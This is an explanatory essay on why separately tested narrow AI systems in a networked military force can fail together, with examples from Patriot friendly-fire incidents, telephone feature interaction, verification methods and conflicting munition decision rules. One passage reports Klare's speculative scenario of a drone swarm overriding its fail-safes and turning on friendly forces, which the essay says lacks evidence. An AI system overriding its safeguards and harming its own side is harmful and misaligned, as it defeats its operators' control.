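# Interaction effects among many narrow AI systems in a networked military force

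## What a networked force of narrow AI systems is

In a networked military force, units and machines exchange data and tasks over shared links, so that one system's output becomes another's input. Armed forces have linked radars, command posts and weapons for decades, but more of the linked systems are now automated. Nearly all of the automated ones are narrow AI systems, which are built for one kind of task, such as classifying radar tracks or steering a boat. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, describes American military AI as mostly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

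Different firms build these systems, and different offices buy and test them. Engineers call the result a system of systems, a set of independently built and managed systems that work together to do something none of them could do alone. For example, defending a base from air attack takes both a radar to find targets and interceptors to shoot them down.

### One engagement, link by link

In this example, a coastal base expects attack by small drones. The numbers are invented, but the sequence is ordinary. A radar detects an object eight kilometres away, moving at 50 metres a second. The radar produces a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and heading. The track goes to a classifier, a program that compares it with patterns from earlier examples and attaches a label and a score, such as "attack drone, 0.9".

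Battle-management software takes in the labelled tracks from every sensor on the network and a list of ready interceptors. It then assigns an interceptor to a track, such as interceptor 4 to track 17. A person may have to approve the assignment. The interceptor, itself a small drone, receives the assignment and the target's latest position, flies there, and steers by its own seeker over the last stretch. Whether it hits or misses, it changes what the radar detects next. The radar creates new tracks from the interceptor, any debris, and the original object if it is still coming.

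That last step closes a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns, through other systems, as part of its input. The loop is useful when a miss leads the software to send a second interceptor. But if the classifier labels the first interceptor an attack drone, the software assigns another interceptor to it, and that launch adds one more track. The classifier may have passed its test on attack drones and seabirds, and the interceptor its flight trials, without anyone testing the two together.

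The time available matters as much as the links between systems. Suppose the interceptor has to meet the object no closer than three kilometres from the base. The object reaches that point in 100 seconds, and an interceptor of the same speed needs 60 seconds to fly there, which leaves 40 seconds for the label, the assignment and the approval. An operator with one track on the screen has time to look at a camera picture and think, but an operator with twelve has a little over three seconds for each. The links are the same in both cases, but the second is far closer to tight coupling, where a link between parts is so fast or direct that a fault in one reaches others before anyone can step in.

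### Interaction effects, faults and mistakes

An interaction effect is joint behaviour that arises from how systems affect one another and does not appear when each runs alone. The runaway launches at the coastal base would be an example. A fault in a single part is not an interaction effect, because it also appears when that part is tested alone. For example, a radar with a broken receiver gives bad tracks on the test bench too. An operator's error, such as misreading a display when the machines work as designed, is not an interaction effect either. Repairing parts and retraining crews can therefore leave an interaction effect unchanged.

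During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre (2016) reconstructs both cases in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. On 24 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's automation had labelled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment by which friendly aircraft identify themselves also failed, a weakness that many training exercises had already exposed. The battery could not fire without human approval, but the operator accepted the label and approved the shot. The accident thus combined two machine failures and one human failure, and Scharre judges that any two of them would have been manageable without the third.

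The second case happened on 2 April. After the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot force kept its batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. One battery then registered a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. Electromagnetic interference probably caused it, possibly because units in the field had set up their radars in a non-standard arrangement. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare, but it was in automatic firing mode, so the switch caused it to fire. Its missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be nearby, and investigators could not explain why it steered toward that aircraft.

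If interference between radars produced the track, that part was an interaction effect in the strict sense, because it could have happened with every radar working. An operator confused the modes, an error the design made easy. The standby rule was a precaution adopted because of the first accident, and it introduced the step from standby to ready that proved fatal in the second.

### Perrow's theory and its military readers

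The sociologist Charles Perrow had given a general account of such events in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, some small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however careful the staff. He called a system complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see, and tightly coupled if it lacks the slack that would give people time to notice a surprise and improvise.

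Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve on their line closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed as well. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. For Perrow, the essence of the accident was "the interaction of multiple failures that are not in a direct operational sequence".

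Perrow's theory is weak as a forecast. It holds that accidents are inevitable over a long enough time, which a decade without accidents cannot refute, and Scharre concedes that nobody can predict the rate accurately in advance. Nuclear power and aviation have also become much safer since Perrow wrote. But the theory is right that repeated exposure makes an accident more likely. Let *p* be the chance of a wrong engagement each time a battery observes a friendly aircraft, and *N* the number of such observations. If the observations are independent, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for small *p* is close to 1 − e^(−*pN*). With *p* at one in a million and *N* at two million, the chance is 86 per cent.

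Those values are illustrative, but the scale is realistic. The Iraq war involved sixty Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition sorties, and the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. The two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the Patriot's eleven engagements but a minute fraction of its opportunities for error. A test programme of a few hundred runs would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million observations. But some of the Patriot's problems were easier to detect. Scharre notes that batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

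Scharre added the role of an adversary. In war, unlike in a power station, an enemy is trying to make the system fail. The enemy conceals how its own systems behave and probes for weaknesses in the other side's. Scharre's civilian parallel is the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which competing trading programs worsened a sudden fall in prices. His report mostly compares a weapon that waits for human approval with one that does not, and covers networks of many different systems in less detail.

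The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned in 2021 of "untested complexities of interaction" between AI-enabled and autonomous weapons (quoted by Klare in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*). Engineers have since applied the idea to battle-management networks such as Ukraine's Delta, which merges reports from many sensors on one digital map. They argue that even reliable subsystems can form damping or amplifying feedback loops once they are connected. This argument rests more on general systems theory than on recorded incidents.

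Klare goes further and imagines swarms whose "group-mind" overrides its fail-safes and turns on friendly forces. He offers no evidence that any system is close to this. The problem can also arise without a group-mind. The runaway launches at the coastal base required a wrong label and a list of ready interceptors, but no intelligence in the ordinary sense.

### Emergence that designers want

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a whole system that is not written into any single part, and it may be wanted or unwanted. Perrow saw unplanned interactions as a source of danger, but some weapons designers deliberately seek something similar.

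Ants are the usual illustration. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes how a colony can find the shortest route to food although no ant compares routes. Each ant leaves a scent and tends to follow scent. Ants on the shorter path return sooner, so scent builds up there faster and draws more ants. This is an amplifying feedback loop, like the one at the coastal base, but here it helps the colony.

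Two US Air Force officers, Byrnes and Olson, proposed building weapons on this principle in *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022). They divide weapons by where designers put the governing logic. In a direct function weapon, such as a guided missile, the device contains all the logic it needs. An emergent function weapon consists of many devices, none of much use alone, whose simple local rules produce the intended effect only when there are enough devices. They give the example of ants, four of which wander about while 40 or 400 organise themselves. Such a weapon would search with little advance planning and no central controller, and its path would result from the devices' reactions to one another and to the terrain.

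Rules that produce the wanted behaviour are hard to find. Byrnes and Olson recall that roboticists who worked this way in the 1990s had trouble predicting what behaviour a given set of rules would produce, and they expect designers to need extensive simulation to find the rare combinations that work. Designers would therefore be choosing rules for behaviour already observed in a simulation, which includes only what its builders thought to include. Outside the simulation, the same rules may produce something else. Hälterlein makes the related argument that a robotic swarm inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their advantages, though he bases this on military documents and complexity theory, not on trials.

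Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022 that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm as a whole becomes more reliable and robust, partly because it is harder for an enemy to defend against. He gives no measurements, but a hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose each of ten drones has a 30% chance of overlooking a target. If their misses are independent, all ten will overlook it about six times in a million. Ten identical drones on identical paths would tend to miss together, and varied individual behaviour helps keep their misses independent.

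Variation among drones can strengthen a swarm, which benefits anyone who judges the swarm by its mission. But the same variation can make work harder for a friendly air-defence battery nearby, which meets the drones one at a time and has to classify each from its flight path. Trusilo is right that predictability depends on the level at which one looks, and neighbouring systems in a networked force often have to look at individual drones rather than the whole swarm.

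### What forces have fielded by late 2026

Automation has gone furthest in the early links of the engagement chain. Maven Smart System, the targeting software that Palantir supplies to the US military, relies mainly on computer vision to pick out objects in imagery. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, Maven raised the number of targets processed per day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and then to 5,000 after it added a large language model. Five thousand a day is about one every 17 seconds, with the work split among however many people review the targets.

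At the far end of the chain, Ukrainian drones carry software that recognises targets, and some can continue to a chosen target after losing contact with the pilot. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems there still need at least one human pilot. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame, writing in Salon in September 2026, reports a probable Russian exception, the V2U, which can apparently select and attack targets with no operator after launch. She adds that drones with such functions are a small share of the millions both sides have used. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had communications equipment that would suggest an operator was controlling them. Such a drone may be highly autonomous but barely networked, so it is useful to distinguish autonomy from networking.

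Writers disagree about whether anyone has fielded a swarm. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet*, said they had seen no true swarm anywhere. They reserve the word for a group of drones that keeps a shared picture and jointly decides what to do next with no central controller. This excludes a hundred drones under one operator and drones that follow a leader. Bates runs a company that sells software for this kind of swarming, so such a strict definition should be treated with some caution. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, assert that Ukraine already uses swarm systems. Much of the disagreement is probably about what "swarm" means. Steckler calls the technology immature, vulnerable to jamming and still under at least one pilot's control, which seems the safest description.

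The more ambitious American projects are being tested. The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are semi-autonomous jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. In September 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) described a coming exercise, Emerald Flag, as a completely new opportunity to test how the jets work with crewed aircraft. The jets first flew in formation on 26 October, using Shield AI's software, and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*; UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*). Shield AI did not disclose how many took part. It expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, so the other systems on the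 network could have to work with jets that behave slightly differently each day.

Software that would let one operator command a mixed group of air, land and sea drones was still in development that November, according to a Pentagon announcement reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026).

Military hardware is arriving faster than the means to coordinate it. Replicator, a Pentagon programme that promised thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025, had delivered only hundreds by then. But ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems that the department sent in 2026 to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. These counts show that attack drones and counter-drone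 systems are going to the same command in large numbers, but not that the machines exchange data or tasks with one another. A dedicated Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin work by October 2027.

Such purchases don't settle the question of interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to work together, in their decisions as well as their data formats. The Pentagon has abolished its old joint process for setting requirements, which was slow but defined what the military needed. Steckler doubts that reorganised buying offices alone will ensure that systems bought by the Army, Navy and Air Force can fight together, and he recommends clear minimum requirements for integration across systems.

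## Why systems that pass their own tests can fail together

A test shows how a system behaves under the conditions its testers chose. The results predict how it will behave in the field only if conditions there are similar. For a machine working alone, the relevant conditions include weather, terrain and the enemy. In a networked force, they also include every other system close enough to affect it, so a test without those systems does not match the conditions in the field.

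Suppose the makers of the classifier at the coastal base tested it on thousands of tracks from attack drones and seabirds, but none from interceptors, and it mislabelled one in 1,000. Suppose also that it would mislabel 40 per cent of interceptors, which are small and fly much as attack drones do. If interceptors make up 5 per cent of the tracks once the base is under attack, the overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1 per cent. That is 21 times the rate in the test, although the testers did their work properly and nobody has changed the classifier since. Testing it on more seabirds would have made the original estimate more precise but would not have revealed the errors on interceptors.

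Two systems can fail together without exchanging data. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes how one system's choices can create situations that a second system never met in training. The second may then behave oddly, and so may any inflexible system that relies on it. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) describes the same problem in groups of AI agents. Each agent can behave as intended while the group does something nobody wanted, and sometimes this appears only at large scale or after deployment. Both arguments are based on how such systems operate, not on a count of failures.

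Armed forces could long test machines separately because people dealt with the mismatches between them. Testers checked that each machine did its own job, and the services trained people to make the machines work together. An operator who sees a strange track, for example, can radio someone to ask about it. Porter and colleagues write that "though our doctrine is joint, our testing is not", and they think this was tolerable while people linked the machines. It becomes less tolerable as automation removes those people.

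### The arithmetic of joint testing

The number of combinations to test jointly grows quickly as systems are added. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three, and 1,048,555 groups of two or more in total. The last figure is the 2^20 possible selections minus the empty one and the twenty single systems.

Each group also needs many trials, because a failure may be rare. Suppose testers run *N* independent trials of one pair and observe no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*N* when *p* is small. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that one pair fails less than once in 1,000 trials. Doing the same for each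 of the 190 pairs takes about 570,000 trials. At ten minutes a trial, that is nearly eleven years of testing around the clock.

This is still a modest standard. The 95 per cent confidence applies to each pair separately, and to be 95 per cent confident about all 190 pairs at once, testers would need roughly 8,200 clean trials per pair, or 1.6 million in total. If every pair failed once in 1,000 encounters, a mission in which each pair met once would have a 17 per cent chance of at least one failure, assuming the failures were independent.

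Defence programmes are not used to looking for such rare events. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, note that the usual risk chart covers already identified dangers with a probability of around 5 per cent. Sixty trials without a failure are enough to rule out a rate that high. They argue that a programme for complex autonomous systems must show that catastrophic failures nobody has identified are extremely rare.

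Testers could avoid running 570,000 trials by running all twenty systems together, so that each trial exercised many pairs at once. Three thousand trials of the whole force without a failure would put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the failure rate per mission, however many groups the force contains. But testers would have to assemble all twenty systems 3,000 times, and the result would hold only for missions like the ones in the test. If a patrol boat and an interceptor met in one trial out of fifty, 3,000 trials would include only 60 meetings, and the upper bound on that pair's failure rate per meeting would be 5 per cent. That looser bound would matter if the force moved to a port where the two met every day.

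Combinatorial testing covers many pairs of systems in few runs by including many combinations of settings in each run. Eight well-chosen runs are enough to test every pair among twenty systems in all four combinations of on and off. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled and autonomous systems before they enter service, includes the technique among its examples of up-to-date methods. Combinatorial testing is good at finding two systems that clash whenever both are on, but eight runs would almost certainly miss a clash that happens once in 1,000 encounters.

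### What the count leaves out

Most of the million groups never interact. A minehunting boat and a drone that delivers blood to field hospitals may never share a link, a target or airspace. Porter and colleagues treat the force as a sparse network and suggest ranking its connections by how likely, important and inflexible they are, so that testers can focus their trials on a few of them.

Checking pairs also captures some interactions among larger groups. *Feature-Interaction Aware Configuration Prioritization for Configurable Code* (2019), a study of software with many optional parts, gives an example with three parts, X, K and Z. X and K share one variable, and K and Z share another, so checking those two pairs captures the interaction among all three.

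Testing systems in pairs can miss failures that occur in larger groups. Suppose three systems share a radio link and each needs 40 per cent of its capacity. Any two need 80 per cent and work well, so every pair test would succeed. All three together need 120 per cent, so some messages arrive late or not at all. Porter and colleagues predict that pair tests will not be enough for military systems, partly because odd behaviour in one pair can affect a third system.

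Interactions can be dense. Vogelsang and Fuhrmann (2017) analysed the software design of a future car in *Why Feature Dependencies Challenge the Requirements Engineering of Automotive Systems* and found that at least 85 per cent of its features depended on one another. This is a share of features, not of pairs, and a car is a single product whose parts have to work closely together. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how densely a military force is connected, but it is a reason to check the connections before assuming that most do not matter.

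The count is too low for pairs that do interact. If each system has three software versions in service, each pair has nine combinations of versions. If messages between the two systems can also arrive in five meaningfully different orders, each pair has 45 cases. The 190 pairs then have 8,550 cases, and running 3,000 trials of each would take almost 26 million trials. Overnight software updates, which Shield AI expects for the Air Force's new drone jets, would make some of that evidence out of date.

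A system's surroundings further multiply the number of possible cases. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly teammates, and estimates that one autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

Engineers often test products that face more conditions than anyone could try. Tate and Sparrow give the example of a car tyre. Nobody can test it on every combination of surface, temperature and moisture, but engineers know which factors matter and that grip mostly changes smoothly as they vary. They can therefore test a few well-chosen combinations and use statistics to estimate the results for the rest. This method, called design of experiments, works only if few factors matter and engineers know in advance what they are and where performance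 may change abruptly.

Tate and Sparrow argue that autonomous systems will not generally meet all these conditions. Links between systems make smoothness especially doubtful. If battle-management software launches an interceptor at any track with a score of 0.9 or more, a rise from 0.89 to 0.91 puts another object in the sky.

### Feature interaction in telephone software

Telephone companies faced this problem decades ago. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let them add optional features to the basic service, and separate teams often built those features. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999), written at AT&T, defines a feature interaction as any way one feature modifies or influences another in determining how the whole system behaves.

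One of her examples involves Call Blocking and Voice Mail. When someone on the subscriber's blocked list calls, Call Blocking plays a ringing tone to the caller but keeps the subscriber's phone silent. Voice Mail takes a message when nobody answers a call. With both switched on, the blocked caller hears ringing, nobody answers, and Voice Mail offers to take a message from the person the subscriber wanted to avoid. Neither feature has a bug, and each works properly alone, but Call Blocking imitates an unanswered call, which triggers Voice Mail.

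Zave also describes a clash between two copies of one feature. Call ASAP waits until two telephones are free, rings its owner's, and then rings the other. If Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other, the two copies act at almost the same moment, so neither can get through to both telephones. Both wait briefly, try again together, and fail again, although the telephones are free between attempts. A test with one subscriber would never reveal this problem. Identical drones with identical waiting times could block each other in the same way.

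In *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, Griffeth (1996) examined eight common telephone features and found 37 interactions in their specifications, spread across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Engineers already knew about these interactions and had resolved many of them, so the count is not a failure rate. The usual fix was crude. Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling both relied on a brief press of the switch that hangs up the phone, so the network often turned one of them off while the other was active.

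Chu (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, finds the same approach in software for autonomous drones, where one feature keeps running and the others shut down. This is a poor solution if a feature that shuts down was also important. Chu instead proposes temporarily lowering the features' performance requirements so that they can run together.

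Zave insists that many interactions are good. If two features can both handle a busy line, for example, designers may give one priority. The other then departs from its own specification, as the designers intended. So testers cannot find the harmful interactions just by looking for departures from each system's specification. Someone has to decide what the systems should do together, and a force that buys its systems through many offices may not have assigned anyone to do that.

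Zave also doubted that better technology would remove the problem. She listed eight common causes and expected internet telephony to ease only one, the use of a single signal for several meanings. Others, such as conflicting goals and competition for a shared resource, are just as likely among drones and radars.

### Proving joint behaviour from separate parts

The best reply to the counting argument is that engineers can sometimes prove how systems will behave together without trying every combination. The method is called compositional or assume-guarantee verification. For each component, engineers write down what it needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return. The statement ⟨*A*, *M*, *P*⟩ means that component *M* has property *P* whenever its surroundings satisfy assumption *A*. The simplest rule of inference is:

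If ⟨*A*, *M*₁, *P*⟩ and ⟨true, *M*₂, *A*⟩, then ⟨true, *M*₁ ∥ *M*₂, *P*⟩.

Here "true" means the statement needs no assumption, and ∥ means the two components run together. If the first component works whenever *A* holds, and the second always makes *A* hold, then the first works when the two run together. A force of twenty systems might then need about twenty proofs, plus a check that every assumption matches another system's guarantee. A proof also covers a one-in-a-million case that testing would probably miss.

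For example, a radar might guide an interceptor to a target. The wanted property *P* is that the target is in view when the interceptor's seeker switches on. The seeker covers a circle with a radius of 120 metres around the target's reported position. The interceptor's engineers can prove *P* from the assumption *A* that this position is at most 100 metres wrong, because 100 is less than 120. The radar's engineers then prove *A*. Their radar is at most 40 metres wrong, and the target, moving at 50 metres a second, travels at most 50 metres in the one second or less that the message takes to arrive, so the total error is at most 90 metres. Together, the two proofs establish *P*, although neither team has analysed the other's design.

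Now suppose someone connects a video feed to the same radio link, and messages start to take two seconds. The error can then reach 140 metres, so the target may be outside the circle. The radar proof depended on a fast link but didn't state this as an assumption. A stated assumption can also be false. If the engineers assumed a top speed of 50 metres a second and the enemy sends a drone that flies at 90, the error can reach 130 metres.

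Circular assumptions are harder to spot. Suppose the interceptor has no satellite navigation and corrects its position from the radar's measurements, while the radar corrects its alignment from the interceptor's position reports. One team proves that the reports are accurate if the measurements are, and the other proves the converse. Both proofs are correct, but both machines can still be wrong. If the radar drifts out of alignment, the interceptor adopts the error, and its reports then appear to confirm the radar's measurements.

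Engineers can turn some circular arguments into sound ones by ordering the steps in time. If both machines start out accurate, and each machine's accuracy at any second follows from the other's accuracy a second earlier, then both stay accurate. But after a single error from outside, the argument no longer guarantees that both are accurate, and nothing in it shows that they will become accurate again.

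Finding suitable assumptions is the main difficulty of the approach, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). It is hardest for an interaction nobody has thought of, because an engineer who did not foresee the video feed would not have written an assumption about it.

### What learned components change

Programs that learn from examples make guarantees harder to state. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) deals with this by separating the controller and the physics of the vehicle, which engineers can analyse with established methods, from the sensor and the neural network that interprets its data, which they cannot analyse precisely. Engineers can then prove that the first part is safe, assuming the sensor and network detect the vehicle's surroundings well enough, but they still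 need evidence for that assumption.

The guarantee for the classifier at the coastal base would be something like "labels every interceptor correctly". But nobody can define exactly what counts as an interceptor in terms of radar returns, which is largely why engineers trained a classifier instead of programming one. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which extends the telephone problem to combinations of machine-learning models, traces most ordinary feature interactions to weak specifications, but learned models often have no full specification to strengthen.

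Engineers can replace the strict guarantee with a statistical one. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Păsăreanu (2025) divides a task into scenarios with different environmental conditions and, for each scenario, replaces the neural network with a simple probability model based on the network's record on a stored dataset. The method then bounds the chance of error however the conditions vary. Păsăreanu illustrates it with a simulated small racing car and a system that guides aircraft along taxiways.

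This improves on testing whole systems by trial and error. But each probability comes from data about a particular scenario, and a new system on the network may create a scenario that the data do not include. The original problem then returns, because the data are also a sample of an environment. The 3/*N* rule also still applies, so it takes about 3,000 examples without an error to show that the network errs less than once in 1,000.

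Retraining can also invalidate earlier test results. The Department of Defense warns testers in its 2024 manual that repeated training on the same data may produce different models. A guarantee for last month's classifier therefore does not automatically cover this month's, even if the training data are the same. Tate and Sparrow also point out that engineers generally cannot work backwards from a neural network's bad output to all the inputs that would cause it. This removes one of the usual ways of finding dangerous situations before they happen.

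In its 2025 guidebook for autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends formal verification, the family of mathematical methods that includes assume-guarantee proofs, as a way to improve test coverage. But it does not list formal verification among its methods for making separately developed systems work together.

### What defence testers say about joint behaviour

Since at least 2012, American rules have called for evidence about how systems behave together. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons that year required testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour in complex operational environments. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, Ilachinski (2017) found that existing test practice did not provide for such analysis.

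The guidance has improved since then. The 2024 manual requires testers to evaluate how an AI model interacts with the other parts of its system and to record emergent behaviour. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists emergent behaviour among the critical areas for testing during development. The department's guidebook for autonomous systems warns that subsystems may appear to work well separately but be ineffective or inconsistent together.

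But the 2024 manual concentrates on the parts inside one system, not on separate systems in one force. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) until test methods for them mature. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) does mention other systems in its rules for cybersecurity tests, where a realistic environment may include, "as applicable", those that exchange information with the system under test. An interceptor that only flies through a radar's field of view would not clearly qualify.

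More money would remove only some of the limits of live testing. Porter and colleagues consider a full joint exercise for every new system far too expensive, and they note that real enemy equipment is rarely available. American fighters can play the part of Chinese stealth aircraft because human pilots can agree to pretend, which is harder for a neural network. If an autonomous fighter ignores an American F-35 that is playing the enemy, testers may not know whether it has failed or has correctly recognised a friend. Large exercises also involve so many changing factors that tracing odd behaviour to its cause is nearly impossible.

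Simulation is cheaper and safer than live testing, and the department's 2025 guidebook describes fast simulations that could examine an autonomous system in trillions of scenarios. But staff on one important programme told Porter and colleagues that its most detailed simulations ran slower than real time. Testers can speed up a simulation by simplifying the machines or their surroundings, but in 2020 nobody knew how much detail they could safely remove. A simulator that omits radio congestion, for example, will never show three systems overloading a link. Testers also have to check a simulation of joint behaviour against data from real systems operating together, which individual programmes are unlikely to have.

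It is also unclear who should do the testing and who should fix the problems it finds. If an Air Force system causes an Army system to misbehave, Porter and colleagues expect each service to want the other to fix it. Usually, a new system must be made to work with a list of older ones. Porter and colleagues think this will become practically impossible for systems that learn their behaviour, and that it will sometimes be easier to change the older system. Tate and Sparrow wrote in 2018 that nobody yet knew, in general, how to determine how much testing of an autonomous system would be enough.

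## When the rules of two systems conflict

Two systems can each follow their own rules correctly and still fail together when no action satisfies both sets of rules. Suppose the coastal base has a supply drone that must keep at least 100 metres from other aircraft, and an escort drone that must stay within 50 metres of the drone it protects. Both pass their tests. The supply drone moves aside when testers fly other aircraft past it, and the escort keeps up with an ordinary drone. But when the base sends the escort out to protect the supply drone, the escort closes to 50 metres, the supply drone moves away, and the faster escort closes in again. They repeat this until a battery runs low, moving off the planned route as they do.

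The rules require the two drones to be at least 100 metres apart and at most 50, which is impossible. Better sensors would not help, because each drone already has the other's exact position. Someone has to change one of the rules or decide which takes priority. Telephone engineers often resolved such conflicts by turning one feature off, but a drone that ignores its spacing rule may hit something.

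One system can also invalidate an assumption built into another, even if their rules are compatible. Slides by Stottler Henke (2025), a contractor whose projects include scheduling satellite antennas, give the example of a robot that digs a trench across ground another robot is planning to cross. Sharing more information would help in this case, because the second robot can go round the trench if the first announces it in time. The slides also list shared resources that robots may have to compete for, including radio frequencies, power, relay antennas and sunlight. Stottler Henke advises engineers to watch for unintended interactions and sketch a proof, though a proof can miss a shared resource that nobody thought to include.

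### Two munitions and one vehicle

Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined conflicts between autonomous weapons in CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025). He opens with a fictional case set in 2035, in which a surveillance drone at 5,000 metres spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A nearby commander sends the only two available loitering munitions, drones that can circle over an area before diving onto a target, to check the vehicle and destroy it. The two munitions come from different manufacturers.

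One munition labels the vehicle an enemy tank and the other labels it a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming prevents them from reaching an operator who could settle the matter. They don't have time to fly back into contact because their batteries are running low and the vehicle is about to move.

At least one label is wrong. The interaction effect is what the pair does next, not the error itself, which the same munition would presumably make flying alone. A lone munition acts on its own label, but with two, the result depends on how their rules for handling disagreement combine, and two manufacturers may have written those rules without consulting each other. Wallin points out that the munitions could exchange labels and still be unable to agree on what to do.

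Wallin mentions three possible answers. The munitions could rely on the surveillance drone, which may well have the best sensors. They could call off the attack if anything casts doubt on the original report. Or each could act on its own logic. He does not choose between them, but an example with invented numbers shows the drawbacks of each.

### What each decision rule costs

Suppose each munition mislabels 5 per cent of friendly carriers as enemy tanks and 10 per cent of enemy tanks as friendly carriers, and the two munitions make their mistakes independently. The commander sent them because the surveillance drone had already reported the vehicle as an enemy.

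| Rule | Chance of attacking a friendly carrier | Chance of leaving an enemy tank alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either munition may attack | 9.75% | 1% |
| Both must agree | 0.25% | 19% |
| The first munition to report decides | 5% | 10% |
| The surveillance drone's report stands | 100% | 0% |

If either munition may attack alone, a friendly carrier is safe only when both label it correctly, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent. Hardly any tanks escape under this rule, but the risk to the carrier is almost twice what it would be with one munition. If both must agree before attacking, the risk to the carrier falls to one in 400, but nearly one tank in five escapes.

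A rule that the first report wins can mean two things. If it means the first munition to report, the pair is exactly as accurate as a single munition, and a tailwind may determine which munition reports first. If it means the surveillance drone's original report, the munitions attack every vehicle they reach, including every friendly carrier the drone mislabelled. Their own checks are then ignored, although the commander sent them to check the vehicle as well as strike it.

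A majority vote among the three machines gives the same result as letting either munition attack, because the surveillance drone's report already counts as one vote for "enemy" and a single munition's label is enough to make a majority. Three munitions voting without the surveillance drone would do much better, attacking 0.7 per cent of friendly carriers and leaving 2.8 per cent of tanks alone, provided their mistakes were independent. But munitions trained on the same pictures would tend to make the same mistakes.

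Letting the more confident munition decide has a different problem, because confidence scores from two manufacturers' classifiers may not mean the same thing. When they give a label a score of 0.95, one classifier might be right 95 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The rule would then favour the classifier whose scores are too high.

The choice of rule matters more in larger groups. With ten munitions, letting any one of them attack puts a friendly carrier at 40 per cent risk, while requiring all ten to agree lets 65 per cent of tanks escape. Wallin worries about forces with hundreds or thousands of such systems, whose operators might not know that friendly fire was likely.

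A designer can use these error rates to choose a rule in advance, but they aren't enough to decide what to do once two munitions have disagreed. Suppose 80 per cent of the vehicles that the surveillance drone reports as enemies are enemy tanks and the rest are friendly carriers. The munitions will disagree about 18 per cent of the tanks and 9.5 per cent of the carriers. Tanks therefore make up (0.8 × 0.18) / (0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.095), or 88 per cent, of the vehicles they disagree about. Attacking all of these vehicles would hit about 7.6 tanks for every friendly carrier.

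Whether a munition should attack a tank that might be friendly depends on how much worse it is to kill a friendly crew than to let an enemy tank escape. For some probabilities that the tank is friendly, an engineer who considers it five times worse should program the munition to attack, and one who considers it twenty times worse should program it to hold fire. If two munitions have the same information and both work as their makers intended, one could therefore attack while the other holds fire.

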